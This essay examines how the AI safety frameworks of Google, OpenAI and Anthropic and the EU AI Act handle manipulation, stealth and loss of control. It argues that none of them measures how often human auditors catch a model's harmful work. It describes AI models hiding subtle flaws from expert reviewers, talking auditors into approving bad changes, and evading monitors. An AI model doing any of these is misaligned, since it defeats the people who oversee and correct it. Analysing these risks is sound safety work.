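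This level covers use inside the company. Once a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses. If it finds that risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google can also accept the risk without further safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations. A developer that did this would be relying on its belief that the model is well behaved, which human audits are supposed to support.

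Google does not define basic oversight or measure how well its reviewers provide it, but whether a model can get past reviewers depends as much on the reviewers as on the model. If a company doubled its output of code without hiring more reviewers, an unchanged model could go from below the level to above it. Google does a new assessment mainly when a model's capabilities have materially increased, so it could easily miss a decline in its own reviewing.

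### OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from late 2023, tracked persuasion as a dangerous ability. OpenAI removed the category when it revised the framework in April 2025, and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. The revised framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked category, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical". Because persuasion is no longer a tracked category, a model's persuasive ability does not trigger either requirement.

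OpenAI now tracks an ability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The tracked categories include biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI puts bypassing safety mechanisms in a second group, for risks it is still learning to assess.

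On 28 May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four categories of risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI sets no capability tiers for manipulation and argues that measures such as monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than testing a model beforehand.

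This argument is reasonable for influence campaigns, which leave traces across many accounts, where investigators can find patterns that no laboratory test would show. It fails for auditing, because a model's conversations with its developer's staff mostly take place before release, and watching customers' accounts can't reveal that the model talked a reviewer into approving a bad change. OpenAI's earlier comparison of GPT-4o with Reddit users was a crude test, but it gave a number to compare with the next model's.

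In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its safety rulebook outdated and was rewriting it.

### Flaws that survive expert review

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to stating a limit on human auditing, in its three tiers for loss of control. A tier 1 model can reliably complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives only in narrow situations when heavily prompted. A tier 2 model does sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade several ways of detecting misbehaviour, for example by inserting subtle flaws that survive expert review. At tier 3, people can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading their control, even by monitoring its reasoning.

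OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, and the wording of tier 2 allows very different readings. Suppose one company puts a model in tier 2 if 5% of its flaws get past an expert, and another waits until 95% do. If auditors examine 10% of the work and never drop a flaw they have found, they have a 9.5% chance of catching each attempt by a model just at the first company's threshold, and a 0.5% chance at the second's. Ordinary human error would be enough to meet the first company's threshold, since none of the 30 developers in Edmundson and colleagues' experiment found all seven security holes.

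Tier 2 is also about hiding flaws rather than defending them. If experts usually notice a model's flaws but the model then persuades them to ignore the flaws, it doesn't clearly fit the example, although the harmful change goes through in both cases.

OpenAI can still use a model that reaches a tier, but it does not deploy the model if it judges the risk that remains after its safeguards to be too high. It has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule this out. If OpenAI applied that caution here, it would need evidence of how often its expert reviewers catch hidden flaws before placing a strong coding model below tier 2.

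### The people in OpenAI's training rules

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case eventually, but accepts that it will be hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

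Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, staff should review training data by hand as well as with AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A live monitor should catch as much misaligned behaviour as possible, alert a person on call, and be able to pause the run automatically. Several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. These managers should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

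A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This is a sensible way to deal with an absent reviewer, but it doesn't help with one who acknowledges the alert without investigating, or who investigates and believes a false explanation. A monitor set to catch nearly everything will also produce many false alarms, which make both mistakes more likely. The vetoes have a similar weakness, since every manager could be reading the same misleading evidence.

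The guidelines do not cover deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also evaluates *monitorability*, or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that plans to cheat is easier to monitor if it writes the plan down.

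At the start of December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit, and the criteria for the first limit should focus on how well the models can be monitored. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

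If companies adopted the proposal, oversight would for the first time help determine how capable a model may become, but capability is hard to measure. OpenAI wants to base the limits on *perplexity* and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning a deception or defending a flaw without moving closer to the limit.

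### Anthropic's judgement about its own staff

In its risk reports of February and April 2026, Anthropic offers only an untested judgement that its models could not convincingly justify blatant misbehaviour to staff. The judgement does not cover subtle misbehaviour, which is much easier to explain away.

The February report's conclusion that the risk is low depends partly on experts routinely reviewing critical safety work. That condition guards against the reviews stopping, but it would still be met if experts read everything carefully and missed most of the flaws.

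Anthropic has not published how often its own reviewers back down when a model defends a real fault. Its closest published test is an October 2026 experiment in which professional analysts, choosing between defensible methods, usually picked the one the agent secretly favored.

### European rules on oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the overseer must, under the Act, know what the system can and cannot do, guard against automation bias, interpret the results correctly, and be able to reject them or shut the system down. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

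High-risk uses under the EU AI Act include decisions about employment, credit, justice and education. An AI company's review of code written by its own model would not normally count. The duties for high-risk uses have not started yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028.

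Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out that an inspector can see that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that overseer catches 95% of errors or 5%. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI's help. Telling people to stay alert to the bias, as the Act does, protects much less than checking whether they have it.

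Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in practice overturn its output. This rule would be harder to apply to an auditor who always accepts the model's explanation, because the auditor still has the formal authority to reject a change.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to the most capable models whatever their use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as its public summary of how it follows the code. The framework describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It covers models that evade their developer's controls under a separate category, loss of control, and in some cases extends that assessment to internal use. A model that misled an auditor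 would fit better under loss of control than under manipulation.

### Who measures the auditor

| Rule or report | What it measures | On whom | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, harmful manipulation | Changes in attitudes and behaviour | Members of the public | Systematic, substantial influence that adds severe harm | Safety case before release, stronger security |
| Google, stealth | Ability to get round basic oversight | The model | Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | Periodic risk assessments, including internal use |
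| OpenAI, harmful manipulation | Mainly misuse after release | Users of the model | None | Monitoring and other safeguards |
| OpenAI, loss of control | Ability to do expert work and evade detection | The model | Tier 2: flaws can survive expert review | No deployment if the remaining risk is too high |
| OpenAI, training guidelines | Evidence of safety and live alerts | The model in training | A manager's veto or an unanswered alert | The run stops or pauses |
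| Anthropic's risk reports | Staff's view of the model's ability to justify misbehaviour | No test on auditors | None stated | Doubt about the conclusion if expert review lapses |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether people can oversee and override the system | Overseers of high-risk systems | No catch rate | Legal duties from December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks, including manipulation | Mainly the public, in OpenAI's summary | OpenAI sets none for manipulation | The developer assesses and reduces the risk |

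None of these rules requires a developer to measure how often its auditors catch harmful work. Google's manipulation tests measure how well people resist manipulation, but those people are not auditors. Google's stealth level and OpenAI's tier 2 measure the model and assume a standard of oversight that neither company has specified. OpenAI's training guidelines assume that the person who answers an alert will judge it well. Article 14 requires a capable overseer but doesn't require anyone to test whether the overseer is capable. Anthropic relies on investigations that it admits it has not tested.

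Outside reviewers could supply some of the missing measurements. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case had much less time and access. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with the company.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for METR and three other organisations to carry out assessments from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months to examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether people or monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The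 blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will not get the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

Apollo's work on detection could show whether a model leaves signs of sabotage that an auditor could find. To learn how reliable its audits are, OpenAI would also have to record how often its reviewers notice those signs and how many reviewers change their minds after seeing the model's explanation.
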